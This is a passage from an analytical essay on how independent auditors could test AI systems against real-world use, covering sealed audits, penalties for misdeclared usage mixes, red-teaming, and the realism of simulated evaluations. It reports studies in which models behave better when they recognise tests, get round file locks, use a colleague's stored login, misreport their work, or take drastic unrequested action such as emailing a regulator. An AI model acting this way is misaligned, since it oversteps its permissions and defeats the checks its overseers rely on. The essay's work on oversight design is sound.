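The evaluators' freedom was in dispute from the start. On 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it didn't want the right to approve full reports, but would remove confidential information.

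Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as the company does. If that happens, METR could tell a regulator whether a description of use was honest, but not what happens on the wards of a hospital that runs Anthropic's model inside its own software.

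OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which calls for less.

Under OpenAI's rule, the developer and the assessor must agree on the scope before testing. Some agreement is unavoidable, because an assessor can't plan tests without knowing what access it will have. But the scope also includes the uses that the assessor will examine, so a developer that has to consent to it can keep hospital use out. The assessor's full control over its conclusions would then make no difference to the hospital.

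### Delay and deadlock

Developers replace their models quickly, so a long argument about a specification could outlast the model it concerns. TRACE adds to this problem because a replay is valid only for the model version the auditor tested.

Much of the argument over a specification can take place before the model exists. A hospital network could agree with an auditor on a specification for questions about medicines, and use it for one model after another until its patients or practices changed. Disputes about proportions also need little new testing if the auditor has reported a failure rate for each kind of patient. The auditor needs to run new replays only when an objector shows that the specification leaves out a kind of use, or gets the prompt or the tools wrong. A deadline for such objections, perhaps 30 days from publication of the draft, would stop them from dragging on.

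Deadlock is harder to prevent, because it can suit one of the parties. Suppose the developer and the hospital can't agree and the auditor declares the claim undetermined. If the developer may sell the assistant to hospitals anyway, it has an incentive to keep disagreeing. If an undetermined claim blocks the sale, the developer will want to settle, but a competitor with standing to object could keep the product off the market by refusing every compromise.

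If the parties cannot agree by the deadline, the auditor or a public authority could impose a specification and give written reasons. Another option is to drop the requirement for agreement and publish a result for each specification that meets a basic standard of evidence, such as figures from a real hospital's records. This seems better for buyers, and it removes the reward for stalling, because the hospital's 7% would appear even if the developer rejected it.

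### Trade secrets

Outsiders can't challenge a specification they aren't allowed to read. A complete one would include the system prompt, which a company may consider proprietary, and the proportions could reveal which customers the company is winning. The hospital also has confidential information, including its patients' records. The Reuters report describes disputes over redactions that arise when an evaluator needs information to judge a risk and the company considers it confidential.

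Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would see the full version. California's SB 813 has a modest safeguard of this kind. Recognised auditors may redact trade secrets from their annual reports, but must describe and justify what they removed and keep the original for five years.

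Outsiders can raise many objections without seeing the confidential parts of a specification. A hospital network doesn't need to read the system prompt to see that 20% is too low a share of complicated patients. So a developer could publish the broad proportions, the exclusions and the time window, and show the prompt and tools only to the auditor. But the hospital network would then depend on the auditor to notice problems caused by the prompt itself, for instance if an instruction to keep answers short led the assistant to leave out warnings.

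### Capture by the developer

A developer that chooses and pays the auditor can influence it without breaking any rule. SB 813 forbids recognised auditors from accepting payment that depends on the result, but a disappointed developer can hire a different auditor the following year. In CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says the problem is money, because evaluators need a viable way to support themselves. The report also covers three employees OpenAI dismissed in October. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell an embedded evaluator less.

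Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them dependent on the company they audit. AB 1405 already bars auditors from assigning anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the audited company in the previous 12 months. How far such rules change what auditors find is an empirical question.

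Letting outsiders object gives some protection even when the auditor is weak, because a hospital doesn't need the developer's business. But a hospital network may get a discount from the developer, or may have spent so much on the assistant that it no longer wants to hear about failures. Large institutions can also afford lawyers and statisticians that a rural clinic can't. If only those who pay can object, the specification will come to reflect well-funded hospitals, where a pharmacist may be on hand to catch the assistant's mistakes. A fund that all developers pay into could pay for replays for small clinics and patients' groups, as long as someone other than the developers decides which objections to support.

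## The case for sampling real use or testing the worst case instead

Even if outsiders can contest a specification, it is still somebody's description of ordinary use, and the parties who have the resources to argue will influence it most. Two other approaches don't rely on such a description. An auditor can randomly sample what people do with the system, so that the mix of test cases comes from real use. Or testers can ignore ordinary use and look for the worst that anyone could make the system do.

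deVadoss works out the sampling approach in detail. He begins with a milder measure, which lets a company declare its own mix of uses but makes it pay if the declaration turns out to be wrong.

### A penalty for declaring the wrong mix

The penalty requires an observer that can see the real traffic, such as the cloud platform hosting the system. Each time someone uses the system, the observer scores the company's declaration. It takes the declared share for each kind of use, subtracts 1 if that kind just occurred or 0 otherwise, squares the result, and adds up the squares. The company pays the average score multiplied by a weight, λ.

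If q is the declared mix and q* the real one, the average score comes to

Σ(qᵢ − q*ᵢ)² + (1 − Σq*ᵢ²).

The company can't change the second part, so it pays least when it declares the truth.

The assistant fails in 2% of chats and 12% of agent tasks, and its real use is 60% chat and 40% agent tasks. Declaring a 90/10 mix adds 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 to the score and raises the chance of passing by about 0.46. If passing is worth 1 to the company, this lie stops benefiting the company once λ exceeds about 2.5. Declaring only chat adds 0.32 to the score and raises the chance of passing by 0.89, so that lie stops benefiting the company once λ exceeds about 2.8.

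Under any penalty, a company still gains from a small enough lie, because halving a small lie roughly halves the benefit but cuts the extra penalty to a quarter. With λ at 10, the company in the example would do best to declare about 39.9% agent tasks instead of 40%, a difference a regulator can tolerate.

deVadoss proves a limit on how much failure a company can profitably hide:

hidden failure ≤ ½ × (highest failure rate − lowest failure rate) × √(C × V / λ),

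where C is the number of kinds of use and V is the value of passing. Halving the limit takes four times the penalty. The guarantee is weak at moderate penalties. With eight kinds of use, failure rates from 1% to 12%, V at 1 and λ at 10, it allows a company to hide up to 4.9 percentage points, about as much as the whole 5% limit.

The penalty did much better in deVadoss's simulation. He generated 500 imaginary deployments with eight kinds of use each, and let each company choose how far to shift its declaration towards the kinds that rarely fail. The true failure rate was above 5% in 421 of the deployments.

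| Penalty weight (λ) | Share of companies that did best by telling the truth | Average distance between declared and real mix | Chance of passing when truly over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 0.622 | 0.457 |
| 1 | 38.0% | 0.330 | 0.342 |
| 2 | 62.2% | 0.146 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 87.6% | 0.009 | 0.0021 |

At a weight of 10, bad systems passed about as rarely as if every company had been honest. About one company in eight still gained by lying, but an average distance of 0.009 can hide only about 0.1 percentage points of failure.

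Even an honest company pays under this formula, a problem deVadoss doesn't discuss. The second part of the score is never zero when there is more than one kind of use. With a 60/40 mix and λ at 10, the honest company would pay 4.8 times what passing is worth to it, and would presumably not apply. A regulator could fix this without changing the incentive to tell the truth by subtracting the score that a perfect declaration would have received, which it can calculate from the same traffic.

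There is no such fix when nobody can see the traffic. deVadoss wants cloud platforms, app stores, payment companies and insurers to demand proof that a system meets its claim, and some of them could observe how the system is used. This role would give them considerable power over AI companies, and he leaves open who would supervise how they use it. When people run a model on their own computers, there may be no observer.

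### How a sealed audit works

deVadoss's sealed audit samples real use, so nobody has to declare a mix. Suppose the retailer's refund agent is about to handle 100,000 chats. The auditor picks 400 at random by their place in the queue (the 17th, the 590th and so on) and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list. This is a string of characters that reveals nothing about the list but lets anyone check later that the auditor hasn't altered it. Once the agent has handled the chats, independent judges decide which of the 400 went wrong, and the auditor reveals the list.

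Because the list is secret, neither the agent nor the company can treat the listed chats differently. The auditor committed to the list in advance, so they can't swap an awkward chat for an easier one. The sample also automatically has roughly the same proportions as the traffic, so if threats make up a tenth of the traffic, they will make up about a tenth of the sample.

deVadoss compares this with an ordinary audit of a system that behaves better when it recognises a test. He assumes that recognition cuts its failures by 60%. A system that really fails 6% of the time and recognises every test would then fail only 2.4% of them.

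| True failure rate (limit 5%) | Ordinary audit, half of tests recognised | Ordinary audit, all tests recognised | Sealed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.087 | 0.743 | 0.002 |
| 8% | 0.005 | 0.371 | below 0.001 |
| 10% | below 0.001 | 0.122 | below 0.001 |

Each figure is the chance that the system wrongly passes an audit of 400 cases. deVadoss calculated the figures for hypothetical systems and tested no real AI system in any of his studies. He also assumed the 60%. If recognition cut failures by only 10%, the system in the top row would fail 5.4% of its tests, which is still over the limit, and an ordinary audit would wrongly pass it less than 2.5% of the time. So the benefit of secrecy, unlike the benefit of having the right proportions, depends on how much real systems change their behaviour, which varies between models and is mostly unmeasured.

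A regulator can use the same sample to grade evaluators. Suppose one evaluator predicted a failure rate of 2.4% from ordinary tests and another predicted the true 6%. If the regulator scores both by their squared error on the 400 sealed cases, the second will have the lower error about 95% of the time. Over several audits, the regulator could learn whose tests predict real use.

The seal hides which chats count, but the company still knows an audit is under way, so it could give the agent a stricter prompt for the 100,000 chats and loosen it later. To prevent this, deVadoss proposes tying the result to a digital fingerprint of the model version, prompts, tools and memory, so that any change to them voids the result. The platform, rather than the company, would check the fingerprint. The result would also expire after a set number of uses.

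### The price of small groups

A random sample contains few people from a small group. deVadoss varied the size of the group in his earlier example, where the system fails 15% of the time for the group and 2% of the time for everyone else.

| Group's share of use | Chance that an audit of 400 passes | Cases needed for a guarantee about the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.849 | 31,200 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 6,240 |
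| 10% | 0.330 | 3,120 |
| 20% | 0.042 | 1,560 |

A sample of 400 would include about four people from the 1% group. Even if all four had no trouble, that would be very weak evidence that the group's failure rate is low, since it takes 72 cases without a failure to be 97.5% confident that a rate is below 5%. A larger audit of the same kind would be worse, because with 1,600 cases the system is almost certain to pass, given that its overall failure rate is only about 2.1%.

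The figure of 31,200 uses assumes that the group makes up 1% of traffic and that the system fails the group 2% of the time. At that failure rate, an auditor would need 312 of the group's cases to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate was under the limit, and 312 is 1% of 31,200.

Judges don't have to examine all 31,200 uses, though. If the records show who belongs to the group, the auditor can sample it more heavily. The auditor shouldn't have every case from the group judged, because a system that recognised a member of the group could then detect the audit. But the auditor could commit to a random half of the group's cases, which would give judges 312 to examine after about 62,400 uses. A popular chatbot would reach that number very quickly, while a hospital tool that answers 500 questions a day would need about four months.

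Somebody has to name the groups first. deVadoss gives this task to the regulator and wants it done before any results are in, because anyone who chose the groups afterwards could pick the ones that suited their argument. Sampling therefore removes the dispute over proportions, but leaves a smaller one over which groups to use.

### Harm before the result

A sealed audit can't begin until people are using the system. If the refund agent fails 6% of the time, about 6,000 of the 100,000 chats will have gone wrong before anyone sees the result. The auditor could draw the 400 chats from the first 2,000, which would cut the failures to about 120 with no loss of precision. But the first customers to try a new agent may not be typical, and if the failures could kill people, even 120 would be too many.

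Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, raise a different problem with judging by outcomes. In their main example, a lender chooses between a risky and a conservative lending rule. The regulator is content with risky lending when the economy will probably do well, but not when the data clearly indicate a downturn. If the regulator punishes every bad outcome severely, the lender lends conservatively even when prospects are good, because it might be unlucky. The lender's expected profit falls from 4 to 2.5, and the regulator is no better off than without regulation. If the regulator inspects the lending rule before the lender uses it, the regulator's payoff rises from 2 to 2.75, minus the cost of the inspection.

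An AI company can be unlucky in the same way. Its agent might have been well within the limit for last year's customers but fail a sealed audit because an organised group of fraudsters turned up. Gillis and colleagues would have the regulator respond to a bad outcome by investigating whether the company's choices were reasonable. In their example, this works as well as inspecting every rule in advance, at a quarter of the expected cost. They add that judging outcomes alone may be enough if conditions in use closely resemble those in training and the penalties are effective. Penalties are less effective when a firm can't lose more than it owns.

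Some harm also never passes through the traffic that an auditor samples. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), the American advocacy group ARI cites unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that serious incidents can happen whether or not a company has released a model. ARI calls checks before release "necessary but insufficient" and also asks for incident reporting. The same incident is a reason not to rely on sampling alone, because a sample of customer traffic doesn't include people who use a model without authorisation.

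### Reading and judging the sample

The judges have to read real conversations. A sealed audit needs far fewer of them than the more than one million that OpenAI replayed, but some users will refuse to let the judges read theirs. Suppose 10% refuse and the system fails in 2% of the remaining uses. The overall failure rate is then above 5% only if the system fails in more than 32% of uses by the people who refused. An auditor could report that figure and let readers decide whether it is plausible. If half of the users refuse, the threshold drops to 8%, and the result is much weaker evidence that the overall rate is below 5%.

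A company that controls the judging can undo all the other precautions. deVadoss says so himself, and treats independent judges as a requirement that no statistical method can replace. The judges' mistakes also matter when failures are uncommon. In a worked example, Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, imagines an AI judge that recognises 90% of good replies and 95% of bad ones. This sounds respectable, but for a system that fails 2% of the time the judge would report

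0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 95% = 11.7%,

more than twice the 5% limit. If people check a sample of the judge's decisions, the auditor can estimate its error rates and correct for them.

Correcting for the judge's mistakes is harder if they differ between systems. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, shows that a true improvement of 2 percentage points can look like a decline of 0.25 points if the judge is 3 points worse at recognising good replies in the new system's style. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias. AI judges are known to favour their own writing, so this could easily happen when a company uses its own model to judge its products.

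An auditor may be able to test agents that use tools without an AI judge. *GroundEval* (2026) describes software that records which tools an agent called, what evidence they returned and what the agent answered, then drafts requirements from that record. A person corrects the draft, and the software scores later runs against it by fixed rules. This would suit a claim such as "never refunds more than the ceiling". It wouldn't help much with rudeness, and the person correcting the draft would have to notice anything the agent did wrong in the original run.

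### When use changes with the system

People adapt to the systems they use. Once customers learn that the refund agent gives in to threats, more of them will make threats. A company that honestly declared 10% threats might then face 40%, and it would incur deVadoss's penalty just as if it had lied. He says he hasn't solved this problem. A sealed audit has a similar weakness, because its sample predates the change in customers' behavior.

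Monitoring can catch some of these changes. deVadoss simulated a system whose failure rate rose after 1,000 uses and monitored it for another 1,000. When the rate rose from 2% to 20%, a statistical alarm went off in every run, after an average of 55 uses. When the rate rose to only 8%, the alarm went off in 45% of runs, and when it did, it took an average of 490 uses. The simulation leaves out mistakes by the judges and delays in learning how a case turned out, so real alarms would probably be slower.

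Having people take over the work after an alarm also has drawbacks. In the simulation with the large jump, switching to a human fallback cut the average number of failures from 220 to 41. The staff still failed 1% of the time, so each task they took over avoided an average of 0.19 failures. If handing over a task is more than 0.19 times as bad as a failure, the switch does more harm than good, which a regulator who counted only failures would miss.

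To limit the false passes that build up when a withdrawn system comes back for another audit, deVadoss tried halving the permitted chance of error each time. Over 24 attempts, this reduced the share of sequences with any false pass to 1%, but acceptable systems passed only 21% of their audits. Another scheme, which lets a company earn a larger error allowance by passing, raised that pass rate to 92%, but 34% of the sequences contained a false pass. Regulators would have to choose between more false passes and more failed audits of acceptable systems.

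### Adding tests where the logs have gaps

Sampling shows how the current system behaves, but an auditor often wants to know how the next one will behave. Suppose the retailer's old agent immediately passed every dispute to staff, and the new one will argue with customers itself. The old logs contain almost nothing about how such arguments develop, and collecting more chats with the old agent wouldn't help.

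In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) offer a way to choose extra tests, called probes. They measure the gap between the data an auditor has and the data the auditor needs. For each combination of situation and action, they divide the square of its share under the new agent by its share in the existing data, then add up the results. The total is 1 when the shares match exactly, and it grows without limit as the data on a needed combination run out.

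If the new agent will spend half its time in disputes and the old logs contain only 2%, the total is 0.5²/0.98 + 0.5²/0.02 = 12.8. If the auditor adds probes that go straight to disputes until the probes make up a tenth of all the data, the total falls to 2.4. The possible error of the estimate depends on this total divided by the amount of data, so an auditor using only old logs would need about six times as many of them as the mixed data contains to do equally well. If the old logs contained no disputes, adding more of them would never be enough.

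Probes can't always start in the situation of interest. A test car, for instance, has to drive into a skid rather than start in one. The method therefore considers only tests that the agent could carry out from a normal start. It runs them in rounds, usually three, and uses the results of each round to plan the next. Li, Bi and Ding tested it in two simple simulated worlds and in a driving study based on logs from the self-driving car company Waymo, and they report that it gave more accurate estimates than other ways of collecting data.

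The method needs more information than auditors usually have. The auditor must know how likely the new agent is to take each action in each situation. A developer could supply this for a driving system with a short list of manoeuvres, but it is harder to supply for a language model, which can write almost anything. The method also assumes that the tests start from the same conditions as the old logs, so it can't help if the new agent attracts different customers.

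### Random checks after approval

Tests may stop predicting real outcomes without anyone noticing. Schultzberg studies this in companies that use test results to decide whether to release a product change. Such a company can learn how a change affects real users by running an experiment in which only some of them get it. If it skips the experiment for changes with excellent test scores, it stops collecting data on the real outcomes of those changes.

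He simulated a company that promised no more than 10% of such releases would fail to help users. Partway through, changes with very high test scores began to make the real outcome worse. The company kept releasing about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them now failed to help. It still ran experiments on changes with middling scores, but these experiments revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulation runs. When the company also ran experiments on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have released on test scores alone, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically within three or four periods.

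This simulation models product decisions, but the same thing could happen to a regulator who approves systems on their test results and investigates only the doubtful ones. Checking the outcomes of a random share of approved systems would show whether the tests still work. That share could be well below 40% if there were many approvals, because the total number of checked cases matters most.

### Testing for the worst case

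For some dangers, typical use hardly matters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made this argument to the NTIA, the American agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) quotes ARC's view that it is "insufficient" to test for dangerous behaviour "under the terms of its intended deployment". ARC wanted "full red-teaming, with access to fine-tuning and other generally available specialized tools". In other words, testers should attack the system as a determined opponent would, and should be allowed to train it further, because an opponent who gets hold of the model can train away its refusals. (ARC's evaluation project later became METR, as METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) notes.)

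The argument for testing the worst case is strongest when a single failure would be a disaster, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A sealed audit of 400 cases would almost certainly miss a failure that is too rare even for OpenAI's much larger replays to measure.

| Claim | Random sample of real use | Worst-case test |
|---|---|---|
| The system can give serious help with a weapon | Very unlikely to include a case | One success proves it |
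| The system can't give such help | Can't show this | Supports it only if the testers are at least as capable as real attackers |
| The system fails in fewer than 5% of uses | Can show this for the period sampled | Shows it only if the rate is below 5% in every kind of use |
| A new system is safe enough to release | Comes too late | Can find dangers before release |

The two approaches come closest on the third claim. An overall failure rate is an average, so it can't be higher than the rate in the worst kind of use. If an assistant failed in 3% of chats and 4% of agent tasks, it would meet a 5% limit under any mix of the two, and nobody would need to argue about proportions. But requiring every kind of use to meet the limit is a demanding standard. The assistant that fails in 2% of chats and 12% of agent tasks would be rejected even for a shop that uses it only for chat. The reasoning also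 covers only the kinds of use that somebody thought to test.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), evaluators can rule out misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, which may require tools attackers lack. This is difficult with a public model because thousands of people can spend months testing it after the evaluators finish.

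Worst-case tests also miss harm that nobody intends. The NTIA quotes another commenter, the Center for Democracy & Technology, which argues that audits before deployment may not fully capture how a system behaves in particular contexts. For example, red-teamers looking for weapons advice would never find the applicants a recruiter wrongly rejects by trusting a ranking tool too much.

Worst-case tests also need a specification. They don't require a description of the ordinary user, but someone has to define the attacker's skills, budget, time and tools. ARC's phrase "generally available" is one such limit, and it changes over time because better tools may become available a month after the test. A developer that writes this description alone could choose an amateur with one afternoon, which would make its model look much safer than it would against a professional team with a year.

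## Whether outsiders can build a realistic distribution without the developer's logs

The hospital network could dispute the developer's share of complicated patients because it had its own records. A patients' group or a small auditor usually has none, so it would have to estimate real use from public data. If that estimate is too inaccurate, the developer can answer any objection by citing logs that nobody else may read. The right to contest a specification would then be of little use unless developers shared some of their usage data.

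An outsider needs test cases that resemble real use and needs to know how common each kind of use is. The best evidence on frequencies comes from ordinary chat, while most work on realistic test cases concerns coding agents.

### Replaying public chats

OpenAI tested what an outsider could do with WildChat, the public dataset that Reflection used as a stand-in for deployment traffic. WildChat contains about a million conversations, collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who agreed to publication in exchange for free access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 randomly chosen conversations from it with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the results with OpenAI's real traffic.

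Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from replaying recent production conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These errors matter most when a system's failure rate is near a limit. If the limit is 5%, an auditor needs an estimate below about 2.9% to allow for an error of a factor of 1.75, or below about 2% to allow for a factor of 2.44. Some errors were much larger than average. In the companion post by Sheahan and Carroll, which covers five models instead of three, 95% of the WildChat estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Allowing for an error that large would require an estimate below about 0.5%. Public chats could therefore help to clear an assistant that hardly ever fails, but they can't show whether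 an assistant near the limit is above or below it.

WildChat exposed new failures better than one might expect. GPT-5.1's tendency to use its browser as a calculator didn't exist when people wrote the WildChat conversations, yet it appeared in the replays at about the same rate as in real use. Old questions can evidently trigger a new failure, as long as people still ask similar things.

The estimates were worst for agent-related behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger in six such categories, including lying about tools and misreporting whether work is finished, than in the other 13. They don't explain how they calculated this figure. A typical estimate in the six can't have been off by a factor of 37, because they make up nearly a third of the categories and 95% of all estimates were within a factor of 11. But the weakness seems real, because a separate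 statistical score was also significantly worse for these categories.

About two-thirds of the conversations in Williams and colleagues' sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The real traffic came from ChatGPT, where people do far less agent work than in Codex, so the test shows little about how well any public dataset would work for coding agents. The researchers say that agents would need separate validation.

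Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either, so the team repeated the grading without it. In the paper, the average error for misalignment categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the post, which included two more models, it rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, understandably, since a grader can hardly detect concealed uncertainty without seeing the reasoning that reveals it.

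### Who can check a public substitute

Nobody outside OpenAI could have calculated these errors, because each one compares WildChat with the company's private traffic. An outsider who replays public chats gets an estimate but no indication of how wrong it might be. OpenAI's figures help only if they also apply to other companies' models. Williams and colleagues say this is unclear, because WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations and may suit OpenAI's models better. Reflection's use of WildChat for its Beam model relies on an assumption that OpenAI's study didn't test.

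Sheahan and Carroll tried WildChat on other companies' models. They gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking of models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and plays the user while the model under test responds. For the 11 models in both rankings, 53 of the 55 pairs came out in the same order.

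This agreement is striking because Petri's scenarios are synthetic and test for serious misconduct, while WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may simply reflect a model's general quality. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether a model stays within a limit. The comparison also included no real traffic from the other three developers. The judge is an OpenAI model and might favour that company's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

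In both publications, OpenAI asks other developers to check public datasets against their own traffic. A developer could do this without releasing any conversations by publishing only the size of the errors. But it should name the dataset in advance, so that it can't try several and endorse the one that makes its models look best.

### Making simulated sessions look real

Replaying a chat requires only its text, but replaying an agent's work also requires the files and programs it was using, which public records seldom include. When Li and colleagues replayed public agent sessions for their study of test recognition, they didn't have the users' computers, so the models could see earlier tool calls but couldn't make new ones. Outside evaluators therefore often simulate the whole session.

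The UK AI Security Institute found that it could simulate ordinary coding sessions quite convincingly. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, its researchers used the institute's own logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, as examples of real use. They had a model summarise the task in each session and ran the same tasks through a modified version of Petri. To make the simulation realistic, they intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic and copied Claude Code's tools and the way it manages long conversations.

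They then showed models one real and one simulated session and asked which was the test. Most models did slightly worse than guessing, and the best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But models could still recognise scenarios as tests when they offered a chance to sabotage safety research. The models often pointed to the high stakes, which were unlike anything in the institute's everyday work.

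The researchers therefore distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as a fake-looking tool result, from suspicion caused by the task. Better simulation can reduce suspicion caused by the environment. Suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable, but it does less harm if the test contains the same mix of tasks as real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there. An auditor who tests a rare disaster scenario can't rely on this, because the task rarely comes up outside tests.

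The institute started with real tasks, so its study shows that an outsider can rebuild the surroundings of a task it already knows, but not that it could guess which tasks people bring. The institute's staff are also unusual users, so their sessions would be a poor guide to a shop's refund chats.

Later studies measure the realism win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge mistakes the test for the real session. A rate of 50% means the judge can't tell them apart, and an accuracy of 62% corresponds to a win rate of 38%. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy from. In tests that tempt a model to cheat on an impossible programming task, the win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. In a scenario about a model resisting its own shutdown,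 more careful rewriting brought the rate to 15%, and adding the library raised it only to 19.3%.

Models also mistake unusual real conversations for tests. When Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations with one another, the judge tended to pick the harmful ones as tests. So an auditor shouldn't expect a harmful scenario to reach 50% against everyday sessions, however good the simulation. The study's comparison sets were also small. One had 25 sessions from one researcher's work, and the other had 30 mixed transcripts.

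Realistic wording isn't enough to make a test look like real use. The LessWrong forum post *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes a tool whose individual prompts were harder to tell from real ones. Long sycophancy tests built with it still looked like tests because of their harmful subject and the way the story unfolded.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses more computing power on each step. A copy of the model under test criticises every simulated message or tool result, the simulator rewrites it, and the copy chooses the most lifelike version. The table shows the effect on Petri's usual scenarios, most of which are far from everyday use.

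| Model under test | Win rate with standard Petri | Win rate with criticism and rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

They also repeated the institute's kind of test with newer models by recreating 50 real Claude Code sessions from the user's first message. They tried the rewriting method and a second method, which runs the model inside the real coding software instead of an imitation. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method alone reached a win rate of 20%, even though the tasks were real. The sessions and simulators differed from the institute's, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the institute's near-parity may not hold for models newer than the ones it tested.

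Making tests more realistic can also change what they test. Under standard Petri, GPT-5.5's most worrying behaviour was drastic, unrequested action, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had proof of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody else to turn to. The rewritten scenarios never created that situation, so its score for concerning behaviour fell, while the other three models' scores rose. The lower score is the better guide to everyday behaviour if that situation is rare in real use, but no simulator can show how often it occurs.

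### Starting from real coding sessions

An auditor can continue a real session instead of inventing one. Lim and Neo (2026) did this in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took 100 public Claude Code sessions and cut each one at a natural break. An AI auditor then played the user and the computer for up to three more exchanges, steering towards a situation in which the agent might overstep its instructions. They repeated this for each combination of three models and three situations, for a total of 900 audits.

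A judge gave these continuations a win rate of 0.42 against other real sessions, close to the 0.43 for the original sessions. Scenarios that the auditor built from scratch scored 0.29. The model voiced suspicion of a test in only five of the 900 audits, and never with certainty. This is the most encouraging result for outsiders, because Lim and Neo work at an independent organisation and used no developer's logs. But the win rates for continuations come from only ten of the sessions, and the transcripts opened with genuine material, which probably raised those rates. The judge was also a small model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a stronger one might notice more.

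The audits also show why realism alone doesn't give a failure rate. In one situation, the agent had to edit a file that the system had locked, and the models got round the lock in 87% to 94% of audits. In another, a colleague's login was stored in a nearby file, and the models used it in 1% to 6% of audits, although in some audits of this situation the agent never came across the login. Neither range measures how often such a situation arises in real use. An agent that gets round the lock 90% of the time would do so in 0.9% of sessions if it met a locked file in one session out of 100, but in only 0.09% if it met one in one session out of 1,000.

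The surrounding instructions matter just as much. When Lim and Neo added a project rule against editing locked files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped getting round the lock completely, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 audits. An auditor would also need to know how many projects have such a rule.

For public software projects, outsiders may be able to count these things. Lim and Neo took their sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions that developers on more than 700 projects chose to publish. Its creators warn that these developers are early adopters and may not be typical. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines some of these sessions with chat histories that developers had posted on the code-hosting site GitHub, for a total of 20,574 sessions.

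*AgentLogs* (2026) is far larger, with 635,886 sessions of GitHub's own cloud agent in 40,565 popular public projects. It collected the sessions without asking developers to opt in, which avoids the bias towards volunteers. It includes failed sessions and records each step, so a researcher could count how often an agent runs into a locked file. However, it covers only one company's agent platform and no private code, such as a bank's, where programmers may work under very different rules.

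Outsiders can use public usage data to find large gaps in a test specification, even when the data can't establish exact proportions. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026), in *Edit, But Verify*, compared tests of code editing with public data on how people use coding assistants. Requests to change existing code make up about 19% of real use, but among more than 150 coding benchmarks, they found only two that tested this with human-written instructions and checked the results by running tests. An outsider could cite the 19% figure to object to a specification that left out code editing, and the objection would hold even if the true share were 15% or 25%.

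There are far fewer public records of AI use outside coding. People don't post hospital questions or refund disputes on GitHub, and WildChat's users weren't talking to a shop's agent. To build a realistic distribution for these uses, an outsider needs information from someone who holds the records.

### Access between nothing and everything

Much of the debate about auditors' access concerns the model. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues consider four things a developer could share: the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the trained model. They conclude that "black-box access", the ability to send inputs to the trained model and read its outputs, is often enough, and they compare it to crash-testing a car. Black-box access can show how the model responds in a given situation. It doesn't show how often that situation arises, just as a crash test doesn't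 show how often drivers crash, and none of the four items includes usage data.

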